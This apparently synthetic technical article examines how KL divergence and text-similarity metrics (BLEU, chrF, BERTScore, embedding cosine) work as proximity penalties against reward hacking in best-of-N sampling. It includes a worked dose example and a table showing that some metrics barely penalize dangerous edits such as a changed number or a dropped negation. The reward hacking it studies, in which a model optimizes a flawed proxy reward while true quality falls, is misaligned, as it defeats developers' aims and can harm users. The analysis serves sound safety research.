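# How the choice of output similarity metric shapes what proximity regularization protects

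## Proximity regularization and the metrics that can measure it

Proximity regularization keeps a language model close to a version its developers already trust while they optimize it. For each prompt, a language model assigns probabilities to possible output texts, and researchers call a model in this role a policy. The trusted version, usually the model before optimization, is the reference policy. Developers change the model, or how they select its outputs, to increase some reward, and the regularizer subtracts a penalty for departing from what the reference policy tends to produce.

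Developers need this penalty because the reward rarely measures exactly what they want. It usually comes from a second model trained on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. This proxy reward is learned from a limited number of comparisons, some of them mislabelled, and strong optimization tends to find its mistakes. The result is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward goes up while true quality falls or stalls.

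### Measuring reward hacking

True quality is expensive to measure because people have to judge it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score is the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models. When they optimized against a proxy, the gold reward rose at first and later declined, even as the proxy reward kept improving.

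Selection on a noisy proxy explains part of this gap. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, choosing outputs with a high proxy reward selects partly for quality and partly for noise. When the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward rises on average by only half as much as the proxy reward. But this kind of noise can only slow the gold reward's rise and, as Gao and colleagues point out, cannot make it fall, so the decline they observed must have another source. One candidate is proxy error that grows as outputs become less like those in the proxy's training data, and staying close to the reference policy is a natural defence against it.

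Collecting more comparisons also helps, though slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. In their theory, the amount of drift from the reference policy that is worth allowing grows with the logarithm itself. Doubling that amount therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, so few developers can collect enough data to make a limit unnecessary.

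### The regularized objective

Developers usually write the limit as a penalty inside the objective:

maximize  E[ R(x, y) ] − β · D(π, π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an output drawn from the optimized policy π, R is the proxy reward, π₀ is the reference policy, and D is some measure of distance between the two policies. The regularization strength β sets how much additional reward is needed to offset a given amount of distance. At β = 0, only the proxy reward counts.

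The formula does not specify D. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) start with an arbitrary penalty on the policy, then consider two specific choices, a distance computed from probabilities and a distance computed from the texts. An output that is far away under one distance can be close under the other.

### Best-of-N sampling

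The objective is easiest to see in best-of-N sampling, which doesn't train the language model. It draws N outputs from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy reward and returns the one with the highest score. Developers can use it even when they have access only to a model's outputs, and when preferences change, they need to update only the reward model.

Best-of-N is still open to reward hacking, because a larger N makes it more likely that one of the samples has a proxy reward higher than it deserves. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, cite an earlier experiment in which performance got worse once N passed 16. A quarter of the preference labels in that experiment were wrong, which is about the rate at which real annotators disagree. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language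 Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which more optimization distorts the output without adding true reward.

Drawing fewer samples keeps the result closer to the reference policy, and with N = 1 the method simply returns one of that policy's outputs, but this is a crude remedy. Suppose the proxy reward gives its top score to a certain kind of bad answer, and the reference policy produces one such answer in fifty. The chance that such an answer is drawn and selected is about 92% with 128 samples and 15% with 8. But the chance of drawing an equally rare excellent answer falls by the same amount, and selection among the remaining outputs still depends on the proxy reward alone.

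A proximity term offers finer control. The developer can keep all N candidates and penalize each one for its distance from typical behaviour, so that a strange output needs a much higher reward than an ordinary one to be selected. This requires a way to measure each individual output's distance.

### KL divergence compares probabilities

The standard choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

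KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],  summed over all outputs y

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the optimized policy and its probability under the reference policy. It doesn't depend on the content of the outputs, so replacing each one with a completely different text while keeping the probabilities the same would give the same number.

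Jinnai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sentences, "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." A reader would take them as the same answer, but KL divergence treats them as separate outcomes, as unrelated as any other pair. If a reference policy produces the first sentence 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and an optimized policy reverses these shares, the KL divergence is about 1.76 (using natural logarithms). If the second sentence were "No, I refuse." instead, the optimized policy would mostly refuse where the reference policy mostly agrees, but the KL divergence would be the same.

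For comparison, best-of-N with 16 samples has a KL divergence of at most 1.84. This comes from the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers had treated as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the formula grows without limit as N increases, but the true divergence never exceeds 0.69.

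A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that behaviour has stayed the same. Gao and colleagues note that a very small but well-targeted change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small. Conversely, some changes raise the divergence without affecting the proxy reward or the gold reward.

When applied to a single candidate in best-of-N, KL divergence also tends to penalize long answers, whatever they contain. For a policy that returns output y with certainty, the formula reduces to −log π₀(y|x), so the penalty depends only on the probability of that exact text under the reference policy. Each additional word lowers that probability. For one prompt, about actors who started their careers on Broadway, Jinnai and colleagues report values from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses from the same model. They found that a penalty of this kind improved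 best-of-N only marginally.

### The MBR objective compares texts

The alternative is to compare the candidate with other outputs of the reference policy. The minimum Bayes risk (MBR) objective does this by averaging:

MBR(y) = (1/N) · Σ U(y, y′),  summed over N samples y′ from the reference policy

U is a similarity metric, a function that takes two texts and returns a score for how alike they are. A candidate that resembles most of the samples gets a high value, and an outlier gets a low one. Jinnai and colleagues add this term to best-of-N, which then returns the candidate with the highest value of

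R(x, y) + β · MBR(y)

The term has a plus sign because it measures closeness, so adding it is equivalent to subtracting a distance. That distance is provably a Wasserstein distance, the smallest total distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. At β = 0, the method is ordinary best-of-N. At a very large β, the proxy reward no longer affects the choice, and the method picks the most central sample.

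The MBR objective is much older than its use as a regularizer. Speech recognition researchers used it to choose among candidate transcripts, and Kumar and Byrne (2004) brought it to translation in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*. Their decoder selects the translation that is closest on average to all the likely translations. The measure of closeness was a free choice from the start, and they tried several loss functions (a loss measures dissimilarity, the reverse of U).

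In one of their examples, two machine translations of a Chinese sentence about trade differ in a single place. One says that Guangdong "exported" high-tech products, while the other has only "Guangdong's high-tech products" and so lacks a verb. Measured against a human translation, the two have identical BLEU scores (26.4%) and word error rates (70.6%), since both measures count matching words. A loss function that compares grammatical structure separates them, with error rates of 65.4% for the version with the verb and 92.3% for the one without. A penalty based on word matching would therefore not have discouraged dropping the verb.

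Kumar and Byrne also describe an extreme case, in which the loss is zero for an identical translation and one for anything else. Under this loss, the best choice is the most probable output. A single-output KL penalty leads to the same choice when β is very large. In this sense, KL divergence behaves like a similarity metric that gives credit only for exact copies. Choosing any other metric means deciding which inexact matches get partial credit.

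A similarity metric can give credit for almost any feature of an output. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that self-consistency, a popular method for reasoning problems, is a form of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer, which amounts to a similarity of one when the answers match and zero when they do not. Used for proximity regularization, that metric would hold the final answer in place and let the reasoning change without penalty. The paper warns more generally that MBR inherits the weaknesses and biases of whatever metric it uses.

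### Three families of similarity metric

Most of the metrics that a developer might put in place of U belong to one of three families.

Surface-overlap metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or character sequences that two texts share.

Embedding metrics use a pretrained neural network to turn the texts into vectors, then measure how closely the vectors align. BERTScore matches the vectors of individual words. Sentence-embedding cosine, which Jinnai and colleagues chose for their main experiments, uses one vector for each whole text.

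Learned metrics, such as COMET and BLEURT, are neural networks trained on human quality ratings to predict the rating a person would give. A recent example is MetricX-25, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues built on the open-weights language model Gemma 3 (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025).

When a learned metric serves as a penalty, its predicted rating is an imperfect measure of similarity. COMET takes the source sentence, the translation and a human reference translation. To use it in the MBR objective, a developer replaces the human translation with another sample from the reference policy. The score then reflects both how close the translation is to that sample and how well it fits the source, and swapping the two outputs can change it. Some learned metrics, such as COMETKiwi, take no reference, so they can serve as a reward but cannot measure how close two outputs are.

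### Why the evidence comes from machine translation

Machine translation researchers have tested these metrics more thoroughly than researchers in any other field, largely out of necessity. A sentence has many acceptable translations, and human judges are slow and expensive, so developers need reliable automatic scores to tell whether a new system is better than the last. Testing a metric, usually by measuring its agreement with human judgments, is called meta-evaluation.

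The main venue is WMT, an annual machine translation conference with a shared task for metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with 16 language pairs, around 20 translation systems per pair and 48 automatic raters. For 14 of the pairs, human annotators marked the errors in each translation and then rated it from 0% to 100%. Each of these translations received two human ratings, so the organizers could treat one annotator as a metric and measure how well people agree with each other. For the other two pairs, the score was calculated from the marked errors, generally by deducting one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

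The organizers check agreement at two levels. They test whether a metric can identify the better of two translation systems (the system level) and whether it ranks translations of the same source text as people do (the segment level). The segment level is more relevant to a proximity penalty because best-of-N also chooses among several outputs for one prompt.

A metric can show good agreement on ordinary translations and still miss some kinds of error, if those errors are rare in the test data. WMT therefore also collects challenge sets, which research teams design to expose particular weaknesses, for example by pairing a good translation with a deliberately damaged copy. In the 2025 sets, some metrics were susceptible to fluent text with irrelevant content. WMT has called for new challenge sets in 2026.

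These results may not hold outside translation. Two good translations of a sentence will mean nearly the same thing, because the source largely fixes what they can say, but two good answers to the question about Broadway actors might not share a single name. WMT's annotators also rated quality, while a proximity penalty is supposed to register departures from the reference policy, including changes in tone or willingness to refuse that a translation test would rarely contain. Someone choosing a penalty therefore needs to know which changes in behaviour each kind of metric penalizes and which it doesn't, as well as how the metric ranks overall.

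## What the penalty can prevent under a given metric

A developer who uses a similarity metric as a penalty needs to know how wrong the proxy reward for an output can be before that output is selected despite the penalty. This limit depends on the distance the metric assigns between the output and its alternatives, and it follows from the MBR objective in a few lines of algebra.

### Why the MBR objective is a Wasserstein distance

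Computing a Wasserstein distance means finding the plan that moves probability from one distribution to the other with the least total work. A plan lists how much probability goes from each output to each other output, and the work for each move is the amount moved multiplied by the distance between the two texts. Finding this plan usually takes some computation, because probability from several outputs can go to several others.

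It takes none when one of the two policies always gives the same output. Jinnai and colleagues prove this for a policy that always returns y, compared with N samples from the reference policy that each hold a probability of 1/N:

1. All the probability starts at y, so none can move from any other output.
2. Every sample has to end up with 1/N, and this can only come from y.
3. That leaves a single possible plan, which moves 1/N from y to each sample. Its cost is the distance.

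With one minus the similarity as the cost, this gives

W(y) = (1/N) · Σ [1 − U(y, y′)] = 1 − MBR(y),  summed over the N samples y′

Jinnai and colleagues use the negative of the similarity as their cost, which drops the constant 1 and doesn't affect which output wins.

This proof does not depend on what U measures, and it would hold even if U assigned a random number to each pair of texts. The result confirms that the MBR objective measures closeness to the samples, but whether that closeness matters depends only on the metric.

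The samples also only approximate the reference policy. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the loss from using n samples very probably shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Going from 32 to 128 samples would therefore halve the bound on this loss.

### The pull towards the centre

Sentence-embedding cosine makes the effect of the penalty easy to work out. Write e(y) for the embedding of y, scaled to length one. The cosine similarity of two texts is then the dot product of their vectors, and the average over all the samples becomes one dot product:

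MBR(y) = e(y) · m,  where m = (1/N) · Σ e(y′)

The penalty depends on the samples only through their average vector m. Outputs that point in the same direction as m have the lowest penalty, so a large β pulls the selection towards the centre of what the reference policy produces.

Jinnai and colleagues measured this pull. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for testing assistants, and compared each response's MBR value with its distance from the centre of the pool. MBR value had a correlation of −0.85 with distance measured in ten dimensions, and 0.08 with the response's log probability, which a KL penalty uses. The algebra above almost guarantees a strong correlation with distance here, because the same embedding model supplied both the similarities and the distances. They repeated the test on German–English translation with COMET, whose score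 isn't a dot product, and found a weaker correlation of −0.67.

The penalty favours outputs that are similar to most of the pool, which is different from making selection behave like the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives one kind of answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, with a similarity of 1 within each kind and 0 between them. The common answer has an MBR value of 0.9 and the rare one 0.1, so the rare answer needs a reward advantage of more than 0.8β to be selected, whether it is a mistake or an improvement on the usual answer. An output unlike anything else in the pool would have an MBR value of about 0, so the penalty hardly distinguishes a rare but legitimate answer from nonsense.

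The penalty doesn't preserve variety either. If the two kinds of answer are equally common, both score 0.5. A model that keeps the even split gets an average penalty of 0.5β, and so does a model that only gives the first kind. The Wasserstein distance between whole policies would distinguish these cases, at 0 for the even split and 0.5 for the single kind, but the penalty can't because it scores one output at a time.

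The penalty is also weaker when the pool of samples is varied. If the pool contains ten unrelated and equally common kinds of answer, a typical output scores 0.1 and an outlier about 0, so their penalties differ by only 0.1β. If the samples were all alike, the difference would be close to β. A β tuned on questions with one right answer may therefore have very little effect on open-ended ones.

The most central output can even be one that the reference policy rarely produces. In the even split, a rare hybrid answer with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both kinds of normal answer would score about 0.71, while the normal answers would each score 0.5.

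*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives a practical example. A customer's router keeps losing its connection, and a support model is prompted to write either a list of steps for fixing it or an email asking for a replacement, but not both. With the learned metric BLEURT as U, the MBR objective selects a response that mixes some steps with a line for the email. It selects this response because it resembles everything else in the pool, even though it breaks the instruction.

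To see how often something like this happens, they built 3,000 pools of responses that differed in a known way, such as in the emotion expressed or in format (paragraph, list or table). Each pool held 25 responses of every type. They then checked whether the selected response was also the most central among responses of its own type. It was in 36.3% of cases with BERTScore and 48.3% with BLEURT, so the presence of other types often changed which response was selected. Both figures are well above the 4% expected from a random choice within a type, and a response that fails the test may still be good. The pools were also more evenly divided than most real ones would be.

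One proposed remedy changes the metric itself, replacing every similarity below a threshold with a small constant so that distant samples stop influencing the choice. On single-turn MT-Bench questions, this raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%, as judged by a language model. On multi-turn questions and on a second benchmark, it did slightly worse than the unmodified metric.

### The largest gap between two penalties

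In best-of-N, adding the same penalty to every candidate does not change which one is selected. The proximity term can therefore keep a bad output b from being chosen over a good output a only through the difference between their penalties.

Many costs obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from one text to another through a third is never cheaper than going directly. For any sample y′,

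cost(b, y′) ≤ cost(b, a) + cost(a, y′)

Averaging both sides over the samples gives W(b) ≤ cost(a, b) + W(a). The same argument works with a and b exchanged, provided that the cost is the same in both directions, so

| β·W(a) − β·W(b) | ≤ β · cost(a, b)

For any set of samples, if the proxy reward of b exceeds that of a by more than β · cost(a, b), then b scores higher than a after the penalty, however rarely the reference policy would have produced b. When a metric gives two texts a cost of zero, the penalty is the same for both at any β. Word overlap, for example, gives zero cost between "Take the red pill before the blue pill" and "Take the blue pill before the red pill".

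The actual gap is often much smaller than this upper bound, and it can favour the wrong output if the reference policy makes a mistake more often than it gets the answer right.

Cosine needs a different bound, because its usual cost, one minus the cosine, violates the triangle inequality. Schubert (2021) points this out in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* and gives alternatives that obey it. For example, with vectors at 0°, 30° and 60°, the cost between the first and third is 0.5, but the costs through the second add up to only 0.134 + 0.134 = 0.268. If all the samples sit at 0°, the outputs at 30° and 60° have MBR values of 0.866 and 0.5. These differ by 0.366, much more than the cost of 0.134 between the two outputs.

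A valid bound comes from the dot product. The gap between two MBR values is (e(a) − e(b)) · m, and m is an average of vectors of length one, so it cannot be longer than one itself. The gap is therefore at most the straight-line distance between the two vectors, which Schubert shows how to write in terms of the cosine:

| MBR(a) − MBR(b) | ≤ √( 2 · (1 − cos(a, b)) )

In terms of the penalty, the limit is β times this square root, or 0.2β for two outputs with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

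That figure is too optimistic for most good outputs. If a points in the direction of m, the gap is the length of m times (1 − cos(a, b)), at most 0.02β for the same pair. Under cosine, small departures from the centre therefore incur almost no penalty. A typical answer with one altered detail is a small departure whenever that detail barely changes the embedding.

### Protection against the worst reward error

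The pair bound applies to two outputs at a time. Ichihara and colleagues prove a result about the whole policy in their work on best-of-N sampling. The result describes the reward errors that a Wasserstein penalty is suited to.

Optimizing with a penalty is equivalent to optimizing without one against an imagined opponent who can alter the reward. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) established a general version of this equivalence. The type of penalty determines which alterations the opponent can make.

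For the Wasserstein penalty, the equivalent problem is

maximize over π the minimum over Δ of  E_π[ R − β·Δ ] + β · E_π₀[ Δ ]

Here E_π is an average over outputs of the policy π, and Δ assigns a number to every output. The opponent may choose any Δ that changes no faster than the cost:

| Δ(x, y) − Δ(x, y′) | ≤ cost(y, y′)  for every pair of outputs

The formula is easier to read if R′ stands for the altered reward R − β·Δ, which is one candidate for the true reward. Up to a constant, the policy then maximizes the smallest possible value of

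E_π[ R′ ] − E_π₀[ R′ ]

This is the improvement over the reference policy, measured by the true reward. A policy that solves the problem maximizes the improvement guaranteed across every candidate for the true reward that the condition allows. Adding a constant to R′ doesn't change the improvement, which is why the condition restricts only how much the error varies between outputs.

As in the pair bound, the guarantee covers two outputs only when the error in the proxy reward differs between them by at most β times their distance under the metric. If the distance is 0.1 and β is 2, the proxy reward may overrate one output relative to the other by up to 0.2. If the metric scores two outputs as identical, their distance is zero, and the guarantee does not cover any difference in error between them.

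Such an error can arise even if the reward model doesn't score the bad output higher. If it gives a correct answer and a dangerous one the same score, the difference between its errors on the two answers equals the full difference in their true quality. If the metric also assigns almost no distance between them, the condition fails by a wide margin. Developers should therefore worry most about changes that affect neither the reward model's score nor the measured distance. Using similar neural networks for the reward model and the metric could make such changes more common.

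The corresponding result for KL divergence comes from Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. Ichihara and colleagues apply it to best-of-N sampling, where the error Δ has to satisfy

Σ π₀(y|x) · exp( Δ(x, y) / β ) ≤ 1,  summed over all outputs y

If the reference policy produces an output with probability p, the proxy reward can overrate that output by at most β · log(1/p). This is about 3.9β for an output that appears once in fifty samples and 0.69β for one that appears half the time. In this bound, as in KL divergence, outputs matter only through their probabilities.

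This protection is most useful when the reference policy gives better answers a higher probability. On three datasets, Ichihara and colleagues found correlations ranging from −0.22 to 0.09 between an output's probability and its gold reward, which they give as one reason their stochastic KL method performed poorly.

### Limits of the guarantee

The Wasserstein result applies to a stochastic method, which computes a probability for each candidate and then draws one at random. The version from Jinnai and colleagues is deterministic and picks a single output, and Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't directly apply to it. The difference is clearest when the proxy reward is the same for every candidate. The stochastic method can then match the reference policy exactly and incur no penalty, so it keeps the original variety and cannot do worse than before. The deterministic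 method has to choose one output, and it chooses the most central. That output has the best worst case of any single output, but a mixture of outputs could have a better one.

A second problem is that the proof's cost, one minus the cosine, does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The proof rewrites the Wasserstein distance as a maximum over pairs of functions, then reduces each pair to a single function that changes no faster than the cost. Showing that this reduction leaves the maximum unchanged requires the triangle inequality. Peyré and Cuturi's *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) therefore states the result for a cost that is a true distance, and *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) makes the same assumption.

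For the vectors at 0°, 30° and 60°, moving all the probability from the first output to the third has a transport cost of 0.5. The formula in the theorem gives 0.268 instead, because a function that satisfies the condition can change by at most 0.134 at each of the two steps. With an output at every 10°, the formula would give 0.09.

For any reward error that satisfies the condition, subtracting the cosine-based penalty from the improvement in proxy reward still gives a valid lower limit on the true improvement. However, the chosen policy is no longer guaranteed to be the best one against the worst such error. The set of permitted errors is also smaller than the cosine distances suggest, because the limits along a chain of similar outputs restrict how much the error can differ between its two ends.

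A developer can repair the proof by measuring dissimilarity as √(2(1 − cos)), which is a true distance, but this also affects which output is most central, meaning which has the lowest average dissimilarity. In the earlier example with two equally common kinds of answer and a hybrid, the hybrid has an average dissimilarity of 0.29 under 1 − cos, compared with 0.5 for a normal answer. With the square root, the hybrid averages 0.77 and a normal answer 0.71, so the normal answer is more central. The most central output changes even though both measures rank every pair of texts in the same order.

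The biggest gap in the evidence is that Ichihara and colleagues did not analyse whether the errors of real reward models satisfy either condition. They suggest that errors beyond the theoretical limit may have contributed to the weak results of their KL method. A developer with a gold reward could run a rough check on a pool of outputs by first computing each output's error, which is the proxy reward minus the gold reward. For each pair of outputs, the developer would then divide the absolute difference between their errors by the cost between the texts. The largest ratio is the smallest β that satisfies the Wasserstein condition on that pool. If a few pairs with almost no cost between them push this value far above any usable β, the metric fails to protect on those pairs.

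### A worked example with a tenfold dose

A small example shows how a penalty can block the wrong change. Suppose that a medical assistant can give three answers:

- A: "Do not take more than 50 mg a day"
- P: "Keep the daily dose at or below 50 mg"
- W: "Do not take more than 500 mg a day"

P is a harmless paraphrase of A, and W allows ten times the correct dose. The similarity metric is word-overlap F1. All three sentences have nine words, so F1 is the number of shared words divided by nine. A and W share eight words, A and P share two ("50" and "mg"), and P and W share one ("mg").

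The reference policy produces a pool of five samples, {A, A, A, P, W}. The MBR value of A is (3 + 0.222 + 0.889) / 5 = 0.822, and the same calculation for the others gives:

| Answer | Similarity to A | Similarity to P | Similarity to W | MBR value | Reward advantage needed to beat A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 0.222 | 0.889 | 0.822 | – |
| P (paraphrase) | 0.222 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.356 | 0.467β |
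| W (wrong dose) | 0.889 | 0.111 | 1 | 0.756 | 0.067β |

The wrong dose beats A as soon as its proxy reward is higher by more than 0.067β. The paraphrase needs seven times as much.

Both gaps are within the pair bound because one minus F1 satisfies the triangle inequality when all the texts have the same length (it can fail otherwise). The bound is 0.111β for the gap between A and W and 0.778β for the gap between A and P. The actual gaps are smaller because the pool also contains P and W.

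Suppose the reward model overrates the wrong dose, giving W an advantage of g over A. Because W's distance from A is only 0.067, or one fifteenth, blocking W requires raising β above 15g. At that strength, the penalty also rejects the paraphrase P unless the reward model gives it an advantage of more than 7g, even if P is a better answer, perhaps because patients find it clearer. The penalty therefore protects A's wording much more strongly than its dose.

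The protection also depends on the reference policy usually being right. If W and A swap places in the pool, so that three of the five samples give the wrong dose, W scores 0.8 and A scores 0.778. The penalty then slightly favours the overdose, and a larger β makes this worse.

A KL penalty on single outputs makes the paraphrase and the wrong dose equally hard to select if the reference policy's probabilities match the shares in the original pool. P and W then each have a probability of one fifth and A has three fifths, so both alternatives need the same advantage over A, about 1.1β. This is still better than word overlap, which makes the paraphrase harder to select than the wrong dose.

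An embedding metric might give cosine similarities of 0.85 between A and P, 0.95 between A and W, and 0.80 between P and W (values assumed for illustration). The MBR values are then 0.96 for A, 0.87 for P and 0.93 for W, so the wrong dose needs an advantage above 0.03β and the paraphrase needs one above 0.09β. Blocking an error of size g now takes a β above 33g, more than twice as much as before, and the paraphrase then needs an advantage above 3g. This threshold is lower than the earlier 7g, despite the larger β and the raw similarities being closer together.

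Exchanging the first two assumed values gives the paraphrase a similarity of 0.95 to A and the wrong dose a similarity of 0.85. A β above 11g then blocks the error, and the paraphrase needs an advantage of only about a third of g.

### The penalty ratio

In each version of the example, changing β multiplies both thresholds by the same amount. The relation between them comes from the metric, and a developer can summarize it in one number, the penalty ratio:

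penalty ratio = cost of the harmful edit / cost of the harmless paraphrase

For this pair of changes to A, the penalty ratio under word overlap is 0.111 / 0.778, or one seventh. The ratio is one third under the first set of assumed cosines and 3 under the second.

In these pools, the penalty ratio exactly matches the ratio between the two thresholds. It won't always match, because each MBR value also depends on the other samples. For instance, if the reference policy often produced the paraphrase, the paraphrase would need a smaller advantage to be selected. But when nearly all the samples match the original text, the gap for each change is close to its penalty, so the penalty ratio is a good estimate of the threshold ratio.

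It also indicates whether a suitable β exists. Suppose that a developer wants to block a harmful edit that the proxy reward overrates by g, and to allow a paraphrase whose reward advantage v is deserved. In a pool where nearly every sample matches the original, this requires

β · cost(harmful edit) > g  and  β · cost(paraphrase) < v

A β that satisfies both conditions exists only if the penalty ratio is greater than g/v. When the error and the deserved advantage are equally large, the ratio must exceed 1.

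Rescaling the similarity scores has the same effect as changing β, so it doesn't change the ratio. Taking the square root of the penalty raises the ratio from 0.33 to 0.58 for the first set of assumed cosines. But no transformation that preserves the order of the penalties can move the ratio from below 1 to above it, so if a metric penalizes the wrong dose less than the paraphrase, the developer needs a different metric.

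## What surface-overlap and embedding metrics preserve and permit

The penalty ratio depends on how a metric turns two texts into a number. Metrics that count shared strings and metrics that compare vectors can both penalize a harmless change heavily and a dangerous one very little.

### How BLEU and chrF count shared strings

BLEU works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the comparison text. Each n-gram in the comparison text can match only once, so repeating a word doesn't raise the score. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions:

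BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Precision alone would favour very short candidates, because they contain few words that could fail to match. The brevity penalty BP corrects for this. It equals 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the comparison text and exp(1 − r/c) when it is shorter, where c is the candidate's length and r is the comparison text's length.

If the comparison text is "Anna told Ben not to pay more than 300 dollars" and the candidate drops "not", all nine of the candidate's words match, along with 7 of its 8 two-word runs, 5 of its 7 three-word runs and 3 of its 6 four-word runs. The geometric mean of these precisions is 0.75 and the brevity penalty is 0.89, so BLEU is 0.67 and the distance (one minus the score) is 0.33.

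BLEU is designed for whole test sets, so it adds up the matches over many sentences before dividing by the total number of word runs. On a single short text, BLEU is zero whenever no four-word run matches the reference. Smoothed versions replace the zero with a small positive number, but a good paraphrase can still score about the same as unrelated text.

chrF applies the same idea to characters. It takes runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, and computes an average precision P and an average recall R. Recall is the share of the comparison text's runs that also occur in the candidate. The standard version combines them as

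chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

This formula weights recall more heavily than precision, so omitting material lowers the score more than adding it does. Because the formula matches runs of characters, related forms such as "pay" and "paying" also get partial credit.

### How sentence embeddings and BERTScore compare vectors

A sentence-embedding model splits a text into word pieces (short words or fragments of longer ones) and computes a vector for each piece that also reflects the surrounding words. Many models then average these vectors into the single vector used to compute cosine similarity.

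Jinnai and colleagues used a model of this kind called all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces 768-number vectors. Its model card, Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, describes training on more than a billion pairs of related texts. Given one text from a pair, the model had to pick out the other from a set of randomly sampled texts. Random texts are usually about something else, so recognizing the topic is often enough to find the match.

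The two texts in a pair also don't have to mean the same thing. About 62% of the pairs come from Reddit conversations, and many others match a question with an answer. The model therefore learned which texts belong together more than which texts agree, and a refusal and a compliant answer may both belong with the same request.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed keeping a separate vector for each word piece. BERTScore matches every piece in the comparison text x to the most similar piece in the candidate y, and then does the same in the other direction:

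- recall R = the average, over pieces of x, of the highest cosine with any piece of y
- precision P = the average, over pieces of y, of the highest cosine with any piece of x
- BERTScore F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The matching is greedy, so several pieces can match the same partner, and it ignores position. Word order affects the score only because the vectors depend on context.

Raw BERTScore values fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues suggest an optional rescaling that subtracts a baseline b, the average score of random sentence pairs, and divides by 1 − b. With a baseline of 0.8, this multiplies every BERTScore penalty by five, which leaves the penalty ratio unchanged.

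The other adjustment weights each word by the negative logarithm of the share of comparison texts that contain it, so rare words count more. This can help with unusual numbers or drug names. But if a developer computes the weights from the samples for one prompt, a word that appears in every sample gets a weight of zero. If all the samples contain "not", removing it changes the weighted recall only through any effect on the vectors of neighbouring words.

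### Ten changes and their costs

The first nine changes in the table are to the sentence about Anna and Ben, and the tenth is to "I can't tell you how to do that". The BLEU and chrF penalties are calculated without smoothing and with commas and full stops removed. The last column gives the typical or expected penalty under sentence-embedding cosine.

| Change | Altered text | BLEU cost | chrF cost | Sentence-embedding cost |
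|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Ben should spend 300 dollars at most, Anna said | 1.00 | 0.64 | Low to moderate |
| Changed number | Anna told Ben not to pay more than 3000 dollars | 0.22 | 0.04 | Low, often below a paraphrase |
| Dropped negation | Anna told Ben to pay more than 300 dollars | 0.33 | 0.15 | Low, often below a paraphrase |
| Swapped roles | Ben told Anna not to pay more than 300 dollars | 0.30 | 0.20 | Probably low |
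| Changed name | Anna told Carl not to pay more than 300 dollars | 0.29 | 0.17 | Often high |
| Changed tone | Anna told Ben not to pay more than 300 dollars, genius | 0.11 | 0.03 | Probably low |
| Added sentence | The original, then "He should steal it instead" | 0.37 | 0.11 | Falls steeply as the text gets longer |
| Changed length | Anna told Ben not to | 0.63 | 0.56 | Depends on whether the topic survives |
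| Changed language | Anna sagte Ben, er solle nicht mehr als 300 Dollar bezahlen | 1.00 | 0.77 | Low with a multilingual model |
| Refusal turned into compliance | I can tell you how to do that | 0.29 | 0.19 | Depends on how the model refuses |

BLEU and chrF penalize the paraphrase, the most harmless change in the table, more than any of the edits that reverse or corrupt the message. For the changed number, the penalty ratio is 0.22 under BLEU and about 0.06 under chrF. The chrF ratio is especially low because turning 300 into 3000 adds one character and leaves most of the others in place.

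Zhang and colleagues give an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares two words with the reference and the second only one.

The drop in BLEU from changing a word also depends on the word's position. The name and the number are each one word, but changing the name lowers the score more because it is further from the end of the sentence and so is part of more three- and four-word runs. Either change lowers the score less in a longer text. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word answer lowers BLEU by about 0.03.

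BLEU matches runs of words as well as single words, so it is somewhat sensitive to word order, which a plain word count ignores. It protects order less when whole clauses move. Zhang and colleagues note that BLEU only mildly penalizes turning "A because B" into "B because A", particularly when A and B are long. If the clauses are ten words each and share no words, reversing cause and effect lowers BLEU by only 0.12.

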